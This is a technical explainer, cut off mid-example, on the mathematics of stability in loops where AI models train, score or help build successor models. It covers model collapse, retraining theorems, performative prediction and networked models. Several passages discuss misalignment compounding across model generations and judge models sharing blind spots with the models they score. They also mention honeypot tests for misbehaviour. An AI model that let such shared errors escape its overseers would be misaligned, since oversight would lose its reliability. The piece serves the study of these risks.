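# Stability analysis of feedback loops in which AI systems train or oversee AI systems

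## Feedback loops between AI systems and the tools for judging their stability

Stability analysis is the study of whether a small change dies out, persists or grows in a system whose output becomes its next input. Engineers use it on autopilots and power grids, and ecologists use it on animal populations. AI development now contains feedback loops of this kind, because models help make other models.

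Models train on text that other models wrote. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in January 2026 that Claude constructs many kinds of synthetic data that can be used to train future versions of Claude.

Models also score other models. Claude ranks possible responses for use in training, according to the same announcement.

Models also help build their successors. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase.

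The deliberate form of the training loop is distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another's outputs. A well-known failure of the loop is model collapse, in which models trained over generations on model outputs lose variety and accuracy. The worry about models building their successors is broader. Favaro and Clark think that capable models might discover alignment methods that people have missed, or that the rare misalignment in today's models might compound as those models build the next ones, and they call this one of the things they are least certain about. Here, "compound" means that each generation multiplies the deviation by a factor above 1. Most of the mathematics below concerns that factor and how far a loop can move from its starting point before the factor is no longer a reliable guide to its behavior.

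### One number and one rule

A loop has a state x in one generation and a state x′ in the next. The state can be a whole model or a summary of one, such as an error rate. The loop map F is the rule that turns x into x′, written x′ = F(x). Any system that evolves by such a rule is a dynamical system, as Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: A Dynamical Systems Perspective is Needed to Advance Time Series Modeling*, and dynamical systems theory applies to it whether it consists of neurons, prices or language models.

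The simplest useful loop map is x′ = ax + b, where x is the percentage of answers in which a model makes a particular mistake and x′ is the percentage for the next generation. A fraction a of that percentage carries over from each generation to the next, and each round of training adds b percentage points.

If a = 0.8, b = 1 and the first model never makes the mistake, the rate rises to 1%, 1.8% and 2.44% over the next three rounds and levels off at 5%. Setting x′ = x gives this resting value, x = b/(1−a). The distance d from it follows d′ = ad, so after n rounds the distance is aⁿ times its starting value, which approaches zero whenever |a| < 1.

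With a = 1, the error rate rises by one point every round without leveling off, reaching 20% after twenty rounds. With a = 1.1, each step is larger than the one before, and the rate reaches about 57% after twenty rounds. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the linear rule must eventually fail in both cases. If a is negative, the state alternates between the two sides of the resting value, in swings that shrink if a is above −1 and grow if it is below −1.

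An outside signal usually keeps a below 1. This is information entering the loop that the model did not produce, such as real data, human labels, or the result of running code or checking a proof. Checks against such a signal that remove a fifth of the old mistake each round lower a from 1 to 0.8.

Small differences in the factor a are hard to detect but have large effects over many rounds. Factors of 0.99 and 1.01 leave 95% and 105% of a deviation after five rounds, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After a hundred rounds they leave 37% and 270%. Statisticians can estimate the factor from a record of past states. *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression* (Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin, 2026) does this for systems with several variables by fitting the rule X′ = c + AX + noise, in which the matrix A corresponds to a. The method needs many observations,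 all taken while the system stays near its resting state, but a company that trains a new flagship model every few months collects only a handful a year.

### Several numbers at once

A fixed point, such as b/(1−a), is a state x* that the loop map F leaves unchanged, so F(x*) = x*. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026), a study of models that train on one another's outputs, uses the same definition, with x representing the combined parameters of all the models in the network.

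When the state has more than one component, a single factor a no longer describes what happens to a deviation. An invented example with two components shows what replaces it. Let m be a model's error on some scale, and let s be the error of the model that scores it, with 0 meaning no error. Each round, training moves the model halfway to the scorer's standard, and engineers recalibrate the scorer halfway to the model:

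m′ = 0.5m + 0.5s
s′ = 0.5m + 0.5s

The state (0, 0) is a fixed point. The Jacobian at that point is the matrix of first derivatives of the loop map, with entries Jᵢⱼ = ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ. Here all four entries are 0.5. A small deviation d from the fixed point becomes Jd one round later.

In certain directions, the matrix stretches or shrinks a deviation without changing its direction, so Jv = λv. The number λ is the multiplier, or eigenvalue, for the direction v. This Jacobian has two multipliers. The multiplier is 0 when the model and the scorer are wrong by opposite amounts, and these errors cancel in one round. When they are wrong by the same amount, the multiplier is 1 and the error persists. For example, a start with m = 4 and s = 0 leads to m = 2 and s = 2, after which the model and scorer agree but never lose the error they share.

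A direction v with multiplier 1, where Jv = v, is a neutral direction. The loop neither corrects nor amplifies deviations along it, so repeated pushes accumulate. If each round adds 0.1 to both errors, they reach 10 after a hundred rounds, with the model and the scorer in agreement throughout. Drift is a change that accumulates over many rounds in this way, whether or not any single round looks abnormal. It also occurs when the pushes vary randomly in direction. Random pushes of typical size 0.1 produce a typical deviation of 1 after a hundred rounds, because a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps.

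If an outside signal removes 10% of both errors each round, the multiplier for shared error falls from 1 to 0.9. With the steady push of 0.1, shared error then levels off at 1.

The spectral radius, ρ(J) = max |λᵢ|, is the largest absolute value among the multipliers. It is 1 in the original example and 0.9 with the outside signal. When the spectral radius is below 1, small deviations eventually die out, though some can grow for several rounds first. At least one kind of deviation grows when it is above 1.

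### Near the fixed point and far from it

Judging a loop by its Jacobian at a fixed point is called local, or linearized, analysis. The classical Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies this method. As Hobden and colleagues state it for systems in continuous time, the true system behaves like its linearized version when it is close enough to the fixed point. The theorem applies only if no direction is neutral, and it doesn't specify how close the system must be.

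The loop map x′ = 0.5x + 0.5x³ has a fixed point at 0, where the multiplier is 0.5, so local analysis predicts that deviations halve each round. A loop that starts at 0.9 does return towards 0, going through 0.81, 0.68, 0.49, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.09. A loop that starts at 1.1 moves away, going through 1.22, 1.51, 2.46, 8.67 and 330. The map has two other fixed points, at 1 and −1, each with a multiplier of 2. They mark the edges of the basin of attraction of 0, which is the set of starting states from which the loop ends up at 0.

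Measurements near 0 barely reveal the edge of the basin. Starting at 0.1, this loop moves to 0.0505, while the linear loop x′ = 0.5x, which returns to 0 from any start, moves to 0.05. An experimenter who made only small disturbances would need to measure to within 1% to tell a loop with a finite basin from one that always recovers.

Linear maps cannot have several separate resting states, each with its own basin of attraction. Durstewitz and colleagues call the coexistence of such states multistability and describe it as the rule in high-dimensional complex systems such as the brain and the climate. Nobody has mapped the basins of a loop that runs through a frontier AI laboratory. But such a loop involves billions of interacting weights and many human decisions, so it looks more like the climate than like x′ = ax + b, and it would be odd to assume a single basin without evidence.

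Two further tools cover whole regions. A contraction is a map that brings any two states in a region closer together by at least a constant factor each round: |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ c|x − y|, with c below 1. If a contraction also keeps states inside a closed region, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the region has exactly one fixed point and that every start in the region converges to it. The cubic loop contracts where its derivative, 0.5 + 1.5x², stays below 1, that is, for x between about −0.58 and 0.58. Starts between 0.58 and 1 also converge to 0, but the contraction argument cannot prove it. Similarly, *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that certain AI retraining loops converge in settings where Banach's theorem does not apply.

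A Lyapunov function is a quantity V that falls every round until the loop reaches its resting state x*, so V(F(x)) < V(x) for every other x in the region. It works like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. For the cubic loop, V = x² works. One round multiplies it by (0.5 + 0.5x²)², which is below 1 exactly when x lies between −1 and 1, and this proves stability over the entire basin. Finding V is difficult because there is no general method. Someone who has only measurements of a loop, with no formula for it, can usually test a candidate only on the states the loop has already visited.

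The Jacobian alone cannot show whether a loop is stable along a neutral direction, where the multiplier is exactly 1. For example, the loops x′ = x − x³ and x′ = x + x³ both have a multiplier of 1 at 0, but from nearby starting points the first slowly returns to 0 and the second moves away. The difference comes from the cubic term, which does not appear in the Jacobian at 0. The example of the model and its scorer suggests that neutral directions may not be rare when AI systems judge each other.

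### Settling, settling well, and room to spare

People who call a loop stable may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

For small deviations, the spectral radius usually shows whether a loop settles. A loop that doesn't settle may run away, cycle forever, or wander irregularly within bounds. A short record can mislead. For example, adding a constant push of 0.2 each round to the cubic loop leaves it with no resting state nearby. Yet if the loop starts at 0, its state moves only from 0.52 to 0.60 between rounds 10 and 20, which on a plot would look like a loop coming to rest. The state passes 1 at round 35 and is enormous a few rounds later.

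A stable loop can settle at a bad value. In the loop x′ = ax + b, a determines whether the error rate settles, and a and b together determine where. A loop with a = 0.8 is equally stable whether it settles at 5% or at 50%. The study of networked models includes a two-model example whose fixed point differs from the one the models would have if they did not influence each other. Its stability results apply to whatever fixed point the network has, and only near that point. Judging whether a fixed point is good requires a standard from outside the mathematics, and proposals to use feedback control to keep an AI's values on target need such a standard before they can begin. Anthropic has published one for Claude, the constitution it announced in January 2026, and in the same announcement warned readers to keep in mind the gap between its intentions and how its models behave.

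The multiplier at 0 does not determine how large a push the loop can absorb before it leaves its basin. The cubic loop at rest recovers from any single push smaller than 1, but if the push is repeated every round, the limit drops to about 0.19. At that value the stable resting state meets the unstable one that marks the edge of its basin, and both vanish in a fold bifurcation. The margin shrinks well before that. With a steady push of 0.15, the loop rests at 0.34 and the multiplier there is 0.67, which is comfortably stable by the local test, but the edge is only 0.45 away, down from 1 without the push. Hobden and colleagues describe another way to lose this margin, the subcritical Hopf bifurcation, in which the basin shrinks around a resting point that stays stable until the basin disappears.

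Machine-learning researchers often use "stability" to mean a model's robustness to changes in its data. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) contrast this with its meaning in control engineering, which concerns systems that evolve over time. They point out that most AI systems have been static, meaning that their mapping from input to output doesn't change after training. A chain of static models is still a dynamical system if each one helps to train the next. Every model could perform equally well on familiar and unfamiliar data while some error grew by 10% with each generation.

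### Choosing the state

All of these calculations started from a definition of the state x, which is the hard step for AI. A model's complete state is its weights, which number in the billions. For ten billion weights, the Jacobian would have 10²⁰ entries, and the loop map would have to include a training run and the decisions of the people who set it up. So analysts work with summaries. "Values" and "capabilities" are also summaries, and someone has to choose how to measure them.

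For a summary to serve as a state, its next value must depend only on its present value. A test score fails this condition if two models with the same score can produce successors with very different scores, because no loop map can then be defined on the score alone. Even a summary that meets the condition can hide the part of the state that matters. In the example of the model and its scorer, the disagreement m − s has a multiplier of 0, which is about as stable as possible, but the error they share has a multiplier of 1, so it does not shrink.

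Two measures of AI capabilities disagree about when progress sped up in 2024 and by how much. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into one index, and found that progress in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024. On METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, progress sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both show acceleration, but fitting a loop map to each would give different growth factors. Epoch's index estimate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4, so a single comparison between generations could not reliably detect a change of a point or two.

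The speed of research inside a company is just as hard to measure. Favaro and Clark report that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI, and Favaro and Clark expect the true figure to be somewhat lower. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* later proposed tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where the computing power goes. These are more sensible state variables than a count of lines of code. But even METR, an independent evaluator with privileged access, reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October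 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. *When AI Builds AI*, by the Georgetown research centre CSET, had already judged existing public data, including benchmarks, insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research.

Values are even harder to measure. Anthropic's alignment researchers track a misalignment rate, the share of cases in which Claude misbehaves on chosen tests, including "honeypots" that give it a chance to misbehave. If Claude's values shift in a way that none of the tests brings out, the rate doesn't change.

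Sometimes the tool used to judge a feedback loop is itself part of the loop. Anthropic's success rate for Claude's coding sessions comes from a Claude judge, so an error common to judge and agent would not show up in it. A separate Anthropic test compared the next steps that models and people chose in research sessions. As precautions, Anthropic showed the judge how each session had turned out, which is a form of outside signal, and also ran the comparison on 127 moments where the human's choice had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. This is decent evidence that the judge does not simply favour models, but weaker evidence that judge and model don't share a blind spot.

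Finally, the rule changes between rounds. Anthropic says that its training methods have evolved significantly since 2023, and other developers revise theirs too. A fixed point of last year's loop map may therefore not be one of this year's. How much a deviation grows or shrinks over several generations depends on the product of the factors by which each round multiplies it. If rounds alternate between factors of 0.5 and 1.6, a deviation shrinks by a fifth every two rounds, even though the average factor is 1.05 and half the rounds would seem unstable if examined alone.

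## A model retrained on its own outputs

In the simplest of these loops, a developer samples outputs from a single model, mixes them with real data, trains the model further on the mixture and repeats the process. Whether a deviation shrinks depends mainly on the mixing proportions, so researchers have been able to analyze this loop in detail.

### The retraining map

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, wrote down the loop map for generative models, which learn a probability distribution from examples and then produce new samples from it. Let p_θ be the distribution of a model with parameters θ. One round of retraining replaces θ with the θ′ that maximizes

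E_real[log p_θ′(x)] + λ E_model[log p_θ′(x)]

The first term is the average log-probability of real data under the new model. The second is the same average for samples from the current model, p_θ. The number λ is the amount of synthetic data per unit of real data, so the synthetic share of the mixture is λ/(1+λ). If the sum has several local maxima, the map returns the one nearest to θ, which represents a developer fine-tuning the existing model.

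Let θ* be the parameters that fit the real distribution best, given unlimited data. They maximize the first term by definition. They also maximize the second term when the current model is θ*, because samples from a distribution are, on average, most probable under that same distribution. So θ* is a fixed point for every λ. Whether the loop returns to θ* from nearby depends on three more quantities:

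- α is the curvature of the fit at θ*. It measures how sharply the log-likelihood of real data falls as the parameters move away, in the direction where it falls most gently. The theorem needs α above 0, so that real data pull the model back from every side.
- L is a smoothness constant. It limits how much the curvature of log p_θ(x) can change from one data point x to another.
- ε is the distance between p_θ* and the real distribution, which is the error that remains even in the best model of its kind. Bertrand and colleagues treat it as the quality of the initial model, since that model trains on real data alone.

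The theorem assumes unlimited samples. If λ(1 + Lε/α) is below 1/2, the norm of the Jacobian at θ* is below 1, and retraining converges to θ* from any starting point close enough to it. The theorem gives no bound on how close the starting point must be. The norm is the largest factor by which one round can multiply the size of a deviation from θ*. A norm below 1 is a stronger property than a spectral radius below 1, because it also rules out temporary growth in deviations.

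The proof starts from the fact that the gradient of the sum is zero at its maximum. Differentiating that condition with respect to the old parameters gives

J = (I + λM)⁻¹ λM, with M = A⁻¹B

where A is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood on real data and B is the same matrix on the model's own samples. If the model matched reality perfectly, A and B would be equal and M would be the identity. Otherwise they differ by at most Lε. Dividing by the curvature α shows that the norm of M is at most c = 1 + Lε/α. The norm of J is then at most λc/(1 − λc), which is below 1 exactly when λc is below 1/2.

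That last step is pessimistic because it allows for λM nearly cancelling I. That cannot happen, because A and B both describe the curvature at a maximum, so M has no negative eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue μ of M gives J the multiplier λμ/(1 + λμ), which is below 1 for every finite λ. Bertrand and colleagues left open whether stability requires a condition like theirs. By this calculation, small deviations eventually die out even when such a condition fails, provided that samples are unlimited and each round includes some real data.

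For large neural networks, the assumption about α is harder to defend than the limit on λ. Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same outputs, and the curvature is zero along the directions that connect these settings.

### The mean of a bell curve

A model with one parameter makes the theorem concrete. Suppose that the real data follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with known variance σ², and that the model only has to learn the mean. The best fit to the mixture is the mean of the mixture:

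θ′ = (θ* + λθ)/(1 + λ)

Each round multiplies the deviation from θ* by a = λ/(1 + λ), the synthetic share of the training data. The second derivative of the log-probability is the same at every data point, so L = 0 and the theorem's condition becomes λ < 1/2. At λ = 1 the condition fails, but the deviation still halves every round. Even with nine synthetic examples for each real one, a = 0.9 and the loop is stable.

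If each round draws N fresh samples in total, sampling adds a random error of variance s² = σ²/N to the estimate of the mean. The variance v of the deviation then follows v′ = a²v + s² and settles at s²/(1 − a²). This is 1.3s² when half the data are synthetic, 5.3s² at 90% and 50s² at 99%, so a stable loop can still spend most of its time far from its fixed point. At a = 1 the variance grows by s² each round, as in a random walk.

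A second theorem from Bertrand and colleagues extends this to general models with finite samples. If each round shrinks deviations by a factor ρ and adds an error of at most e, the model ends up within about e/(1 − ρ) of θ* with high probability. For ρ = 0.9, that is 10e. The bound is looser than the Gaussian result, where the typical deviation is 2.3s, because it allows for every error pointing in the same direction. In the theorem, e grows very slowly with the number of rounds.

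Experiments tested the theory by retraining image generators on CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 small photographs of objects, and FFHQ-64, which contains 70,000 images of faces. Each round used all the real images plus λ times as many generated ones, and training lasted for the equivalent of 20 passes over the real data. Models trained only on generated images deteriorated in every case. When the mixture included real images, EDM, a diffusion model (which generates images by removing noise step by step), was stable on CIFAR-10 for every λ from 0 to 1, but on FFHQ-64 only for λ below 0.5.

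The match between 0.5 and the theorem's 1/2 is probably a coincidence, since the 1/2 comes from the pessimistic step in the proof. The exact Jacobian also predicts stability at λ = 1. The failures on faces are more likely due to finite samples and imperfect training, which the Jacobian leaves out.

Developers can also lower the multiplier by correcting the synthetic data before training on it. In *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024) analyzed a correction of strength g that changes the model's distribution from p_θ to (p_θ + g p_θ*)/(1 + g). This raises the theorem's limit from 1/2 to (1+g)/(2+g) and divides the bound on the contraction factor by 1 + g. In the Gaussian example with λ = 1, setting g = 1 lowers the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.25.

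The ideal corrector depends on θ*, which nobody knows, so a practical one needs an outside signal. Gillman and colleagues used a physics simulator to correct a model that generates human movements from text descriptions. After 50 rounds without correction, the model's movements no longer matched the prompts or obeyed the laws of physics. With correction, the model avoided collapse, even with as much synthetic data as real data. A simulator works well for removing impossible movements, but it is presumably less useful against movements that are possible but unlike anything people do.

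### How an average can hide a collapse

Suppose the developer discards the real data after training the first model. Each later model estimates a mean and a variance from n samples of its predecessor's output, using the standard unbiased formula for the variance. Each round multiplies the variance v by a random factor K that averages 1, giving v′ = Kv.

The expected variance therefore never changes, but in any single run the product of the factors K tends towards zero, even though their average is 1. The average of log K is about −1/(n−1), so after t rounds the typical variance is roughly exp(−t/(n−1)) times its starting value. An analyst who used the expected variance as the state of the loop would find a multiplier of 1 and wrongly conclude that the models keep their variety.

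With 100 samples per round, the typical variance after a thousand rounds is about 0.00004 of its starting value. The average variance across runs stays at 1 because about one run in eighty ends with more variance than it started with, and a few of those end with enormously more. Bertrand and colleagues proved that the expected standard deviation shrinks geometrically. In this example it falls to 8% of its starting value, while the typical standard deviation falls to 0.6%. A developer with one chain of models should expect the typical values, not the averages.

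Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 unless the sample size grows fast enough. It grows fast enough exactly when the sum of 1/M_t is finite, where M_t is the number of samples in round t. Sample sizes of 100, 200, 300 and so on grow too slowly, while 100, 400, 900 and so on are enough.

Ott proved that the model's mean settles down in almost every run, because its steps shrink along with the variance. The model usually ends up producing one value over and over, at some finite distance from the true mean. The expected squared distance from the true mean still rises by σ²/n every round without limit, so this average overstates how far the mean drifts in a typical run. Earlier researchers took growth of this kind as evidence of collapse.

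This process is very slow for common features of the data. With a million samples per round, the typical variance takes about a million generations to fall to 37%. Rare features are easier to lose. If a phrase appears three times in an average training set, the next set omits it entirely about 5% of the time, and a model that learns only from that set cannot recover it. This fits the sequence Ott describes from earlier experiments on model collapse, in which models first under-represent rare patterns while average performance looks stable, and only later lose variety and accuracy overall.

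### Replacing data or accumulating it

Developers rarely throw away all their old data. Researchers call a training loop "replace" if each round discards all the old data, and "accumulate" if each round adds new data to a growing pool. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyzes a version of accumulation that resembles collecting text from the web. Each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the latest model, and the developer can't tell them apart.

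In round t, let r_t be the real share of the new batch, n_t the size of the batch and N_t the size of the pool once the batch is in it. The new batch makes up n_t/N_t of the pool, so fresh real data make up r_t n_t/N_t. The round multiplies the expected deviation of the mean by 1 minus that share. Turgeman and Tirer proved that, for Gaussian data, the model converges to the true distribution if and only if

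Σ r_t n_t/N_t = ∞

If the batches are all the same size, each makes up about 1/t of the pool after t rounds. Any constant share of real data, however small, then satisfies the condition, because the sum of 1/t is infinite. The share can even fall toward zero if it does so slowly enough. A share that falls like 1/ln t, which is still 7% after a million rounds, meets the condition, but one that falls like 1/√t, which is 0.1% by then, leaves a permanent error.

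Accumulating data keeps the error bounded even when no new real data are added. The mean squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice that of the first model, because each synthetic batch makes up a smaller share of the pool than the one before and the early real data continue to influence the estimate.

The multiplier for this loop changes over time and approaches 1 as the pool grows. Someone who measured it late would see an almost neutral direction, even though the loop may still be converging. Convergence depends on whether the product of all the multipliers goes to zero.

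Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, as it would with real data alone. Above one half, the error falls as a smaller power of 1/N. Halving it takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%. The error can also rise before it falls, so a company that trains a few generations of models might see only the rise. In a case with 20 initial real samples and batches of 10, the error rose by 25% at a synthetic share of 90% and by 62% at 99%.

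Identifying synthetic data is therefore valuable. In the same setting, with a pool of a million samples and 90% to 95% of each batch synthetic, perfect detection would increase the effective number of real samples about a thousandfold. When synthetic data are in the minority, the gain stays bounded no matter how large the pool becomes.

Turgeman and Tirer also retrained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10. When every batch included some real images, image quality was better in every round than at the start. Without real images, quality never improved, but the deterioration stayed bounded. Contrary to the theory, quality stopped improving after a while when the share of synthetic images was high. They suggest that a simple training method and a small model may be responsible.

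Accumulating data also can't undo a choice that removes information. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies loops in which model-written labels determine which input variables the next model may use. If the labels cause an irrelevant variable to rank above a relevant one, more data of the same kind only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

### Twenty generations of a diffusion model

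The Gaussian formulas reappear in a more realistic setting. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) retrained diffusion models for 20 generations. In each generation, a fixed share of the training data was fresh and the rest came from the current model, without labels to distinguish them. The real distribution was a mixture of five Gaussians in ten dimensions, and they compared fresh shares of 10%, 50% and 90%. They saw similar behavior on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing.

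They measure error by the χ² divergence, the average squared relative difference between the model's distribution and the real one. Mixing in a share r of fresh data multiplies every difference by 1 − r, and therefore the divergence by (1 − r)². Training then adds a new error. An error made m generations ago keeps (1 − r)^(2m) of its original effect. The table compares this rule with what Khelifa and colleagues observed in the Gaussian mixture.

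| Fresh share | Effect left after one generation | Effect left after five | Total if every generation adds an error of 1 | Samples over 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 5.3 | Spread out progressively |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | 1.3 | Spread moderately, kept their structure |
| 90% | 1% | Almost none | 1.01 | Remained stable |

The totals are the values of 1/(1 − a²) from the Gaussian mean, with a equal to the synthetic share. These totals go slightly beyond what Khelifa and colleagues proved. Their discounting theorem, which holds up to constant factors and a bias term, assumes that the errors are small and shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If the error of each generation stays above some minimum, they prove that the divergence can't vanish, but not that it settles at a particular value. They call the existence of a limiting distribution for the loop "a key open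 question".

The samples spread out when the share of fresh data was lowest, whereas the Gaussian narrowed in the replacement loop. "Collapse" therefore covers both increases and decreases in spread, and a monitor that checks only for lost variety could miss the increases. The measures in these studies also compare whole distributions, so they may miss a trait that passes from model to model through fine-tuning but barely changes the overall statistics.

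### Models that influence their own data

A model can shape its future training data without writing any of it. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2021, first released in 2020), and ask when repeated retraining on the resulting data converges.

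Whether repeated retraining converges depends on how strongly the model influences the data. Let κ be the sensitivity of the data, meaning that two models whose parameters are a distance d apart produce data distributions at most κd apart. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss function, and let β be the most that its gradient can change per unit of change in the parameters or the data. The gradients under the two distributions then differ by at most κβd. Because the curvature is at least γ, the retrained models are at most κβd/γ apart. If κ is below γ/β, retraining is a contraction and converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

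Training a model on its own outputs is a special case. For the Gaussian mean with squared loss, β and γ are equal and κ is the synthetic share, λ/(1 + λ). The theorem gives the exact multiplier and holds at any distance from the fixed point. But it requires a loss that curves upward everywhere, which neural networks don't have. The theorem of Bertrand and colleagues requires upward curvature only near θ*, and its guarantee holds only there.

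Perdomo and colleagues gave examples showing that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is not met. In one, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable prediction exists.

A stable model also need not be the best one. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, where θ is the model's adjustment to a baseline prediction of 0.5. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the model correctly predicts heads with probability 0.75. But the squared loss is lowest at θ = 0.33, where the model overstates the probability of heads, because the higher prediction makes heads more likely and the coin easier to predict.

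When κ exceeds the limit, stable models can be very hard to find. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, report a recent proof that finding one is PPAD-hard in general, which computer scientists believe rules out an efficient solution. They avoid the difficulty by deploying a random mixture of models. The mixture is stable if it consists of the successive models from any "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. This holds however the data respond. In the alternating example, a mixture split equally between predictions just above and just below 1/2 produces equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and no single prediction does better on those data. The result is less useful to a developer who wants to deploy only its newest model.

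### A small stable signal

Hardt showed in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (July 2026) that retraining can also converge when the model's influence is strong. He assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. On a video site, for example, the time people spend watching a video depends partly on its quality, f*, and partly on the site's prediction, f, because the site promotes videos with high predictions. Let the average outcome be wf* + bf, where w is the strength of the stable signal, f*, and b is the strength of the feedback.

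If the developer also adds a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, which is a common form of regularization, one round of retraining gives

f′ = (wf* + bf)/(1 + δ)

Each round multiplies any error by b/(1 + δ). With w = 0.1 and b = 3, the model's influence is thirty times as strong as the signal, and without a penalty the error triples every round. A penalty of δ = 6 lowers the multiplier to 0.43, and the loop converges to 0.025f*. The predictions are then one-fortieth of the correct size but still rank the videos correctly. Rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round also stabilizes the loop for any positive b. In this example, it shrinks the misalignment with f* by at least 3% per round.

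The ranking is reliable only if feedback affects all items equally. Suppose two videos have stable signals of 0.10 and 0.12, with feedback strengths of 0.9 and 0.5. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 0.10/(1 − 0.9) = 1 and 0.12/(1 − 0.5) = 0.24, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt's analysis covers this case and notes that the loop converges to a point that may not be proportional to the signal f*. His main results also assume unlimited data and a response that is linear in the prediction, although he extends them to some nonlinear responses.

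When w and b are constant in this mathematical model, each change in the predictions is b/(1 + δ) times the previous change. Three successive models are therefore enough to estimate this multiplier, whether or not the loop converges. The method fails if the feedback strength varies from round to round.

For language models, Hardt takes the stable signal to be a source of high-quality real text. Let P* be that source's probabilities for the next word in a given context, and let P_t be the model's. If a share q_t of the training data comes from the current model, then

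P_{t+1} − P* = q_t (P_t − P*)

The model converges to P* if and only if the product of the synthetic shares q_t goes to zero. If every round contains some synthetic data, this means that the fresh shares, 1 − q_t, must sum to infinity. If 90% of the data are synthetic in every round, the deviation falls by a tenth each round. When the developer pools all past data, Hardt obtains the same kind of criterion as Turgeman and Tirer. If each round adds the same amount of data to the pool and 10% of it is fresh, the deviation falls only as t^(−0.1), so halving it requires the total number of rounds to grow about a thousandfold.

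With no fresh data, q = 1 and Hardt's model doesn't change at all, whereas the Gaussian loses its variance. Hardt's model leaves out this kind of loss because he assumes that training reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly and that every relevant context stays represented, so no rare phrase can vanish by chance. His result is good evidence that modest amounts of real text can correct a language model's systematic errors, but weaker evidence that they preserve rare knowledge, whose survival depends on how often it appears in the fresh text.

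The result also requires P* to be independent of the model. Text that people write with a model's help partly repeats the patterns in that model's output. If half of a 10% fresh share only repeated those patterns, the effective fresh share would be 5% and the multiplier would rise from 0.9 to 0.95. If people permanently changed how they write, P* would change too, and the loop would move toward the new P*.

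## Several models trained on each other's outputs

Developers who gather training text from the web also collect the output of many models, including each other's. An error in one model's output can therefore spread through several other models and return to the first developer's models. Whether it comes back larger depends on which models train on which others' output and on how much synthetic data each one uses.

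*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, by Xiukun Wei, Yang Zhang and Xueru Zhang, extends the single-model retraining map to any number of models. Model i has its own real data and uses λᵢ units of synthetic data per unit of real data. A matrix W records the suppliers: wᵢⱼ is the fraction of model i's synthetic data that comes from model j, so each row of W sums to 1. In every round, the new parameters of model i maximize

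E_real,i[log p_θ(x)] + λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ E_model j[log p_θ(x)]

### A stability condition for the network

The state of this loop is the parameters of all the models together. Near a fixed point, a small change in model j alters its output, which alters what model i learns in the next round. Wei and colleagues prove that one unit of change in model j moves model i by at most βᵢwᵢⱼ, where

βᵢ = λᵢMᵢ / (αᵢ + λᵢ(αᵢ − Lᵢεᵢ))

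is the local amplification factor of model i. As in the single-model theorem, αᵢ is the curvature of the fit to real data and Lᵢ is a smoothness constant. The gap εᵢ is now the largest distance between model i's real data and the output of any of its suppliers. The new quantity, Mᵢ, measures how strongly a change in a supplier's parameters shifts the gradient that trains model i, taking the supplier with the strongest effect.

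Multiplying each row of W by the matching β gives the matrix D = diag(β)W. The spectral radius of the true Jacobian never exceeds ρ(D), the spectral radius of D. So if ρ(D) < 1 and αᵢ > Lᵢεᵢ for every model i, small enough deviations from the fixed point die out.

The theorem assumes that a fixed point exists, and it makes no global claim about where the models go from a distant start.

For the Gaussian mean, Mᵢ equals αᵢ and Lᵢ is zero, so β is the synthetic share, λ/(1+λ). Because the rows of W sum to 1, ρ(D) cannot exceed the largest β, so such models are stable however they are connected. The same holds for any models that reproduce their training mixtures exactly, so a network can be unstable only if some of its models distort what they learn. With exact models, if each training set is at least 10% real, the difference between any two possible histories of the network shrinks by at least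 a tenth per round, wherever they start.

### Two models, wired two ways

Suppose that two models have amplification factors of 0.5 and 1.4. If each trains only on the other's output, then

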